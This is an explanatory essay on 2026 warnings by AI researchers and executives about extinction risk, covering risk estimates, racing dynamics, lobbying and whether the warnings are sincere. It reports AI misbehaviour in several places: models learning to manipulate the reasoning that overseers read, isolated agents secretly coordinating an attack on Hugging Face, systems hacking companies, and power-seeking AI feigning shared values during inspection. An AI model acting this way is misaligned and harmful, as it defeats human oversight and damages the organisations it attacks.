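Pachocki's most specific concern was that OpenAI is gradually losing one of its main ways of checking its models. Researchers can look for bad plans in the reasoning that models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI rewards the result but tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so training gives a model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. The check works less well as models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, learn to manipulate the reasoning, and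 do more without writing anything down.

He concluded that no laboratory had solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He gave no probability of extinction. The best argument he could see for continuing quickly was that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI.

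The same day, OpenAI reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted the contrast and added that OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra model only three days earlier.

Coxon posted his resignation on Tuesday 8 September, according to Axios and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, though Nolan says Monday. He was 27 and had worked on pre-training, which makes models more capable. Of the three people at the centre of the story, only Coxon had left Anthropic, and his job was not safety research, though ABC News referred that week to two "former Anthropic safety researchers".

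"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hinton had said the opposite of Google. In a passage TechSpot quotes, he wrote that many OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He considered both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it, though, as The Next Web stresses, he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

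The technical part of Coxon's warning concerned recursive self-improvement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that he expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. His best-known claim was that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. He also wrote that executives toned this down for the press. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had given up shares that would have vested two months later.

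### Hubinger and Marks

Within about a day, Coxon got support from two people still working at Anthropic, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI systems. Hubinger confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

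Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" but worried about future systems that improve themselves. GDN Online observed that he did not explain how such systems would wipe out humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the two routes experts usually give: people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it.

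Writing in a personal capacity, Marks made five points. First, AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. Second, they carry on because of commercial incentives and because they fear less responsible competitors. Third, they cannot program an AI system to behave as they want, and systems from several developers had recently hacked into real companies. Fourth, existing methods can "nudge" a system towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align it. The plan, as far as one exists, is therefore for each generation of AI to align its successor better than people can align today's systems. Fifth, many staff "desperately want to slow down".

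Marks also wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. An anonymous survey of staff would be much better evidence than his impressions or Coxon's. Other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, though people who agree with a viral post are more likely to speak up than those who don't.

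Reports soon conflated the three warnings. Axios summarised them as a warning that AI could "destroy humans this decade". That is close to Coxon's deadline of about 2030, but Hubinger's estimate extends to 2036. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, attributed Coxon's phrase to researchers in general. The article's summary also said that "the AI industry" had not internalised the stakes, although Coxon had made that complaint about OpenAI and said the opposite about Anthropic.

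### What the executives agreed to on 12 September

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had discovered a way to communicate, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

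Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and keep growing. That would be a catastrophe, but a much smaller one than human extinction.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.
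2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Franzen notes that this commitment did not pause or slow any of the company's training. Amodei wrote that the pacing he proposed "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that it is safe.

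Altman replied within hours, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), but it is unclear from this whether he accepted the whole plan or only the diagnosis. Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, then asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries such as China, and for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models.

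Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. Companies had agreed that they ought to slow down, and two had agreed to let inspectors in, but these commitments fell short of the headline. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the companies' answer that none of them can safely do it alone.

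In November Amodei outlined a proposed law that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Who asked for what

| Warning | Speakers | Harm | Probability | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014 | Executive | Threat to humanity | None | Some regulatory oversight |
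| Altman, 2015 | Future AI executive | End of humanity | None | Regulation |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Scientists and executives | Loss of control, lost jobs, propaganda | None | Six-month pause |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Scientists and executives | Extinction | None | Make it a global priority |
| Right to warn, 2024 | Current and former employees | Inequality to extinction | None | Protection for critics |
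| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Founding scientists and others | Loss of control, extinction | None | Conditional ban |
| Pachocki, 2026 | Executive | Loss of human control | None | Slowdowns, shared standards |
| Coxon, 2026 | Former employee | Extinction | None of his own | Researchers should demand change |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Current employee | Extinction | Over 10% in ten years | None |
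| Marks, 2026 | Current employee | Extinction or similar | None | Slow down |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Executive | Takeover of the internet | None | Inspectors, limits on pace |

AI developers differ much more in what they ask for than in what they fear. Executives have mostly asked for measures that would bind their competitors too, while employees have often addressed their own employers and colleagues. Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom runs a leading AI company, supported the most drastic request, a ban.

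The executives in 2026 described the danger as much closer than the pause letter of 2023 had, but their requests were also milder in one respect. The letter asked companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Amodei wanted progress to continue at a rate that safety work could match. That might delay AI for longer than six months or hardly at all, depending on who judges whether safety work has kept up.

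### Playing with fire and gambling with lives

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety explained that AI systems that seek power would be dangerous because they might pretend to share human values or overpower the people monitoring them. It concluded with a familiar metaphor, that inventing machines more powerful than ourselves is "playing with fire". A metaphor can suggest who is to blame and what to do without arguing for either.

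The phrase "playing with fire" suggests carelessness. People who play with fire underestimate it and may burn themselves as well as others, but they don't usually intend harm. The phrase also suggests that the danger is manageable, since people cook with fire every day and towns have fire brigades and building codes. An executive could accept the comparison and conclude that the industry needs better precautions.

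But fire is a poor comparison for the danger the Center had in mind, because it spreads without a plan and doesn't deliberately stay contained during an inspection so that it can spread later. Musk's comparison to a demon conveys that the opponent has aims of its own, but it makes the risk sound supernatural and gives engineers nothing to test.

Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" blames particular people for knowingly risking the lives of others. The obvious remedy is to take the decision away from them, or at least to ask the people whose lives are at stake. This fits Coxon's view that private companies should not decide alone.

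Häggström (2025) illustrates the point about consent with a taxi ride. A bridge is beginning to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing you and the two relatives beside you. Almost anyone would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. The comparison shows why a driver's willingness to take the risk is not enough without the passengers' consent, though it leaves out most of what AI's supporters hope to gain, such as cures for diseases.

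Amodei argued in November that it was fundamentally wrong to picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can lower the risk through careful training and by holding a model back. He is right that the odds are not fixed, but his answer doesn't address consent. Developers who lower a risk still need permission from the people they expose to it. His September essay did accept that society must have a say in how people use AI.

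Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* interprets the warnings as a threat. He holds the people describing the danger responsible for it because they work for the company that is creating it. That interpretation fits Coxon, who had just left a project, less well than it fits an executive who could stop one.

Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people could judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they run on time and how long it has been since a crash. But regulators made flying safer partly by studying crashes, and they couldn't learn from human extinction in the same way because no one would be left to investigate it.

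### What a 10% chance of extinction means

Hubinger believes there is at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036. He considers existing models low-risk, so most of that risk must come from systems that do not exist yet, rather than being spread evenly over the ten years at about 1% a year.

An insurer can estimate a house's chance of burning down by counting fires in thousands of similar houses, but there is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence. Forecasters have to judge how likely each step towards disaster is, perhaps without writing the steps down. For example, someone might give a 60% chance that superhuman systems arrive within the decade, a 40% chance that they then escape control, and a 45% chance that this kills everyone. These invented numbers multiply to about 11%. A colleague who halves each of them gets a little over 1%, so two sensible people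 can differ eightfold even if no single disagreement looks very large.

Surveys of experts collect more of these judgements, but the results are still judgements, not measurements. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specified that humans had failed to control advanced AI. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it can't be more likely. AI Impacts put the questions to different random groups, so chance may explain part of the gap. The detail in the second question may also have made the disaster easier to imagine.

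People often list such numbers side by side under the label "p(doom)", researchers' slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios mentions 10%, 20% and "sometimes far higher". The figures frequently describe different events. Amodei's 10% to 25% covered any civilisation-scale catastrophe and had no deadline, while Hubinger's covers only the death of everyone within ten years. Hubinger may well be the more pessimistic of the two, even though his number looks lower.

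It is also unclear whether Hubinger assumed that companies would continue as they are. If his warning persuades governments to act, the risk should fall, and humanity's survival would not show that his original estimate was too high.

Time will do little to settle whether Hubinger's 10% or a sceptic's 0.1% is right. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days to which they give a 10% chance, but nobody can repeat the next decade. If Hubinger's fear comes true, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If everyone is still alive in 2036, an observer who considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right should lower the chance that Hubinger was right only from 50% to about 47%, because both forecasts made survival likely.

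Bengio said in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, so he would want action even if Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, and The Next Web notes that some serious researchers put it at effectively zero.

Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but added that it would be reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models. The 10% figure is nearly impossible to validate, but some of the claims behind it are easier to check. Evaluators with access to OpenAI's systems could test Pachocki's claim that its models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they do. Amodei's forecast of six to 12 months from his essay covers March to September 2027. He wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet,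 so he would not be proved wrong if no takeover happened by then. A test on an isolated copy of a large network would be more informative.

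## Whether the warnings are sincere or serve the companies

Many critics think that AI developers' warnings are a business strategy. Their argument usually has three premises:

1. Talk of danger advertises how powerful a company's technology is, which raises the company's value.
2. It steers lawmakers towards distant risks, and towards rules that only large companies can afford to follow.
3. A company that believed its own warning would stop building the technology.

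Someone could accept the first two and still think that the executives are frightened, so most of the weight falls on the third.

### The sceptics' case

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, published one of the fullest versions of the argument that the warnings serve the companies. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI executives with the heads of several American cigarette companies, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 because they worried that scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to call for more research, and other industries copied the tactic for decades. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use a different tactic. While even the nuclear industry always played down its risks, AI executives draw attention to enormous future dangers,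 which makes the present ones look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can handle the technology.

Kayser-Bril thinks the tactic worked in Europe. In 2023 politicians were negotiating the European Union's AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. This fits his account, but governments also had economic reasons to want lighter rules. The European code of practice that followed covers loss of control, so if the warnings had any influence, they may have added duties as well as removing them. Kayser-Bril thinks executives probably noticed that the story was effective and kept telling it, and he does not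 allege a conspiracy.

Cigarette makers denied the danger of smoking because admitting it would have driven customers away, so sceptics need to explain why AI companies' warnings would not do the same. The best explanation is that a cigarette harms the person who buys it, while a model that can break into any computer mainly endangers other people and may be very useful to its owner.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and turns them into fears. Vice applied the idea to warnings of AI doom. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with Cory Doctorow's joke about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds repeats Meta's sales pitch to advertisers. Vinsel's complaint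 was about critics, but AI companies supply both the boast and the fear themselves, as Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, attacked Anthropic from the other political side. After Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay saying that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*), Sacks responded on 14 October 2025 that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

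Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by an industry for its own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that companies have more money than the general public and more reason to influence a particular law. The problem is worse where technology changes quickly and regulators know much less than the industry, as with AI. But Sacks and Kayser-Bril make nearly opposite accusations against the companies, since Sacks thinks their warnings produced too much regulation and Kayser-Bril thinks they produced too little.

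### Do warnings raise a company's value?

Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reported how analysts and investors viewed the warnings. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings agency S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and said the question did not necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought that extreme danger would, if anything, help the companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. He also thought the attention was useful to a company about to sell shares.

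Others saw risks. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some investors feared the White House would respond by taking a stake in a company, which would dilute everyone else's. Mark Malek of the brokerage Siebert worried about more ordinary failures, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value. These interviews are decent evidence that doomsday talk did not scare investors away, but weaker evidence that it attracted any, since the analysts were mainly interested in how fast revenue was growing.

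*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. Shen used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to build daily measures of news about different AI risks, estimated how strongly each American stock moved with unexpected changes in each measure, and tested whether the more sensitive stocks earned different returns. Only news about misinformation had a reliable effect. Buying the most sensitive stocks and selling the least sensitive earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than standard models predict. Peaks in that measure mostly came from news about AI policy, so the effect may concern regulation instead. The study leaves the premise untested because the articles did not yield a usable measure for safety failures, the category that would include loss of control, and because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in those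 years.

Anthropic's share sale is suggestive but hard to interpret. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company went public on 18 November at a value of $1.5 trillion, ten weeks after Coxon resigned. The frightening news that autumn evidently did not ruin the sale. But *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (Marcus, 2026) notes that people had talked of $2 trillion for Anthropic in May, before the hacking incidents became public. Marcus considered legal liability for badly controlled agents a new reason to doubt such valuations, along with price competition from Chinese models and an unfavourable copyright ruling. Because so much changed at once, neither number shows what effect the warnings had. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a researcher could compare the change in their price around a warning with the movement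 of the wider market.

Critics also point to timing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, observed that within a fortnight in June 2026 both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public. That looks bad, but companies that release models this often can rarely publish a warning far from a launch.

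There is even less evidence about sales. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) jokes that a technology able to end civilisation can surely handle some work emails. Serazio, a professor of communication, has studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowered entrepreneurs. The companies therefore seem to prefer a reassuring message when they advertise to ordinary customers, though they might still expect fear to impress investors or corporate buyers.

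Some of the alarming news also makes poor advertising, because customers who want a powerful agent don't want one that breaks into other companies' servers. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reported, in Chinese, a discussion among TechCrunch editors. Kirsten Korosec suggested that constant stories of models breaking their limits amount to showing off, perhaps unintentionally. Sean O'Kane replied that the attack on Hugging Face made it look as though OpenAI did not fully understand how its models behaved, and did not look like polished publicity.

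### What the companies asked for in California

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was a good test of the capture argument. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans that met certain standards, and the state could have sued for large penalties before any harm occurred. If the leading companies wanted rules that only rich firms could afford to follow, one would expect them to have favored this bill.

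Most of the companies opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that rules on national security belonged with the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google and Meta also raised objections, ThePrint reported. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

In July 2024 Anthropic told the legislature that it would support the bill only if lawmakers changed it. It wanted them to drop a planned agency, let companies decide what their safety plans contained, and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident. Under its proposal, the state could still act before any harm occurred if a company had no plan, lied about its plan or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, a company with a poor plan would be liable only if the plan's flaws contributed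 to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so officials might lock in bad ones.

This is a sensible worry about a young science, but acting on it would also have spared Anthropic the parts of the bill most likely to constrain it. Liability after the event also could not remedy extinction, since no courts would remain to impose it. Lawmakers adopted many of the changes. On 21 August Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It expected the burden to fall on large laboratories, including itself, and largely to spare smaller companies.

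Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million.

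Anthropic was the only leading developer the committee listed as a supporter. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) observed that the bill would formalise practices that it and its main rivals already followed. A $1 million penalty equals less than half an hour of Anthropic's research and development spending at its 2026 rate. Rules this cheap are unlikely to shut out many competitors, which weakens the charge of regulatory capture. For the same reason, Anthropic's support for them is little evidence of whether it means its warnings.

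Replying to accusations like Sacks's, Amodei said that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had backed the exemption to protect start-ups. His description of the law is nearly right, but a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents. A typical start-up could not afford to train such a model.

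OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53 fits the capture argument better. Its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it had already committed to working with the federal agency. The proposal could have let those commitments substitute for new ones.

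A year later OpenAI wanted more regulation. In July 2026 Lehane (2026) supported independent audits and incident reports in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, but warned states against "policy creep" and against doing technical reviews better left to federal experts. OpenAI then asked California to require developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing. The Hugging Face attack had fallen outside SB 53's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, Forkast reported. One dealt with child safety, which is a current risk.

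Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) presents the case for suspicion in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that monitoring would require staff and technology that newer companies might struggle to afford, creating a "moat" around OpenAI. He added that the protections might still be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs more easily than young ones. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, made a different complaint, quoted in The Next Web: "You can’t complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails."

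Restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would help companies that charge for access to their own models. In July 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and critics accused it of lobbying for restrictions. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, The State of AI reported. OpenAI and Google also sell access to closed models, yet both signed, so commercial interest alone cannot explain Anthropic's decision not to sign.

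The companies do shape rules for their own convenience, as most industries do. But in 2024 most of them used their influence to defeat heavy regulation, which fits poorly with the claim that they use fear to obtain it.

### A useful warning can still be honest

AI companies may benefit from their warnings and still mean them, just as a surgeon paid for each operation may recommend one because the patient needs it. The benefit is a reason to check the warnings, but it doesn't prove them false. Serazio describes the warnings as part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", which is a claim about their effect. Jacobin goes further, claiming that insiders who talk of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. That is a claim about the insiders' intentions, which evidence of a benefit cannot establish.

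Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suggest adding a camp to the debate for people who think both that the executives may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone. The usual way to check advice from someone who may profit from it is to ask an expert who will not. Geoffrey Hinton, who does not sell an AI model, told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk, though he added that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one.

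Coxon said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sounded more frightened in private. Axios reported something similar after months of conversations with dozens of people at the companies. Fear expressed in private is harder to explain as advertising, although people who talk to a reporter know they have an audience. Better evidence about motive comes from situations where sincere and calculating people would behave differently.

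### Why a frightened company might carry on

Sceptics see the companies' failure to stop as evidence that their warnings are insincere. A simple game with invented numbers shows why it may not be. Companies A and B must each decide whether to stop or keep building more powerful AI. If both stop, there is no danger and each scores zero. If only one continues, it gains 30 from the extra business and its rival loses 10, but there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each company would lose 100. If both continue, each gains only 8 and the chance of catastrophe is 15%.

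| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −20, B: 20 |
| A continues | A: 20, B: −20 | A: −7, B: −7 |

If both companies continue, each gains 8 in business but has a 15% chance of losing 100, for an expected payoff of −7. A does better by continuing whether B stops (20 against 0) or continues (−7 against −20). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get −7, although each would get 0 if both stopped. They continue even though both sincerely believe there is a 15% chance of disaster.

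The result depends on how much the companies care about a catastrophe. If B is going to continue, A gives up 18 in business by stopping and reduces the risk by only five percentage points, which is worthwhile only if A counts a catastrophe as a loss of more than 360. If B has stopped, A gives up 30 by stopping and removes the 10% risk, which is worthwhile if A counts a catastrophe as a loss of more than 300. Between 300 and 360, each company would stop if it could trust the other to do the same, so inspectors who could confirm this might be enough to end the race. Above 360, a company would stop whatever its rival did.

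Someone who really thinks extinction is vastly worse than losing a market therefore cannot use this game by itself to defend continuing. They also need to argue that their own company makes the race safer, as Anthropic has done since 2023. Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that when the company revised its safety policy in February 2026, it wrote that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, this could lead to "a world that is less safe". Suppose that A is the more careful company and that the risk rises from 15% to 20% if it leaves B to continue alone. Then the more A fears a catastrophe, the stronger its reason to stay. But A and B cannot both be the more careful company, and people at each have a strong incentive to believe that theirs is.

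Critics reply that this reasoning creates the race it describes. B continues because it expects A to continue, and A's executives confirm that expectation every time they say that no company can stop alone. Fortune (2026) reported Coxon's complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other than about safety, which describes the same loop from the inside. In the game, each company takes its rival's choice as given, although its own behaviour helps to determine that choice.

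Some evidence supports the critics. In early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold while smaller work continued, The Next Web reported. The pause was short and followed an embarrassing incident, but it suggests that a leading company can slow down somewhat on its own. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in the same article drew the opposite lesson, that only the leaders were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI ever would.

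Many people on both sides also seem willing to stop, or at least slow down, if others do. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 insiders had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. If the signatories were sincere, the companies may be in the version of the game where trust and inspection could solve the problem.

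### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once made a commitment that would have bound it even if its rivals kept developing their models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outpaced its safety procedures.

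On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member defended responding more flexibly instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for published risk reports, external reviewers and a safety roadmap, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company had revised the new version three times by the end of May.

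A promise to pause whatever rivals do is most valuable when rivals are not pausing, because that is when a company will be tempted to continue. Anthropic withdrew such a promise and gave its rivals' progress as the reason. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. There is some merit in openly admitting that one will not keep a promise instead of quietly breaking it later. Anthropic can still pause, but outsiders now have much less reason to expect that it will.

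Before Anthropic's retreat, OpenAI had failed to deliver the computing power it promised its Superalignment team. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat by July.

On 18 November, the day Anthropic completed its share sale, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the abandoned pause commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures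 within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they presumably agreed more that Anthropic was inconsistent than on what it should do instead.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up little or nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act burdensome enough that an insincere speaker would probably not take it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes the classic example, from a 1973 paper by the economist Michael Spence. An employer cannot see which applicants are able, so it offers higher pay to those with more education. If education is much harder for less able people, they will not find it worth getting a degree just to look able. The employer can then use degrees to tell the two groups apart, even if the students learn nothing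 useful. It would learn little from degrees that were equally hard for everyone to get.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not abuse a lead in AI, distinguishes costly signals from actions that make a promise difficult or impossible to break. Anthropic's pause commitment looked a little like such an action, but the company could rewrite it whenever it chose.

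Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change an observer's mind. The observer starts with odds that the speaker is sincere and multiplies them by the probability that a sincere person would do what the speaker did, divided by the probability that an insincere person would. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

An observer might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that an executive is sincere. If a sincere executive would issue a public warning with probability 0.8, and an insincere one would do so with probability 0.6 because warnings are good publicity, the ratio is 4 to 3, and a warning raises the chance of sincerity only to 57%. If a sincere executive would make some large sacrifice with probability 0.2 and an insincere one with probability 0.02, the ratio is 10 to 1, and a sacrifice raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

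| | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| After a warning | 57% | 13% |
| After a costly act | 91% | 53% |
| After no costly act | 45% | 8% |

A sceptic who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the speaker is sincere can reasonably remain a sceptic after hearing the warning, but the sacrifice should raise their estimate to about 50%. The bottom row covers people who don't make the sacrifice. In this example, 80% of sincere people never make it, so its absence lowers the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 45%. Most researchers who say they are worried still work at the companies, but this is weak evidence that they are pretending.

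None of this says whether a warning is correct. People give up careers for mistaken beliefs all the time.

### Resignations, lost shares and dismissals

Coxon's resignation is among the best examples of a costly act. Anthony Ha of TechCrunch distinguished him from executives who talk about risk, because he had made a professional sacrifice for his judgement. Coxon also gave up Anthropic shares that would have vested about two months later, shortly before the company went public at $1.5 trillion. Someone interested only in money would probably have waited. The signal is imperfect because his post drew more than 150 million views, and a person who wanted fame might think that was worth the loss. But he could not have known that the post would spread so much further than earlier resignations had.

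Hinton gave up less by leaving Google, since he was 75 and had already had a long career. But *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces the *New York Times* article in which he said that a part of him regretted his life's work, an admission that is hard to see as advertising.

Early warnings should also be stronger evidence of sincerity than similar statements today, because an insincere person would have had less reason to make them. Elon Musk and Sam Altman gave theirs before OpenAI existed, which makes it unlikely that executives invented the fear to sell chatbots. A sceptic could answer that a frightening story was useful for launching OpenAI, and that Altman may no longer believe what he believed in 2015.

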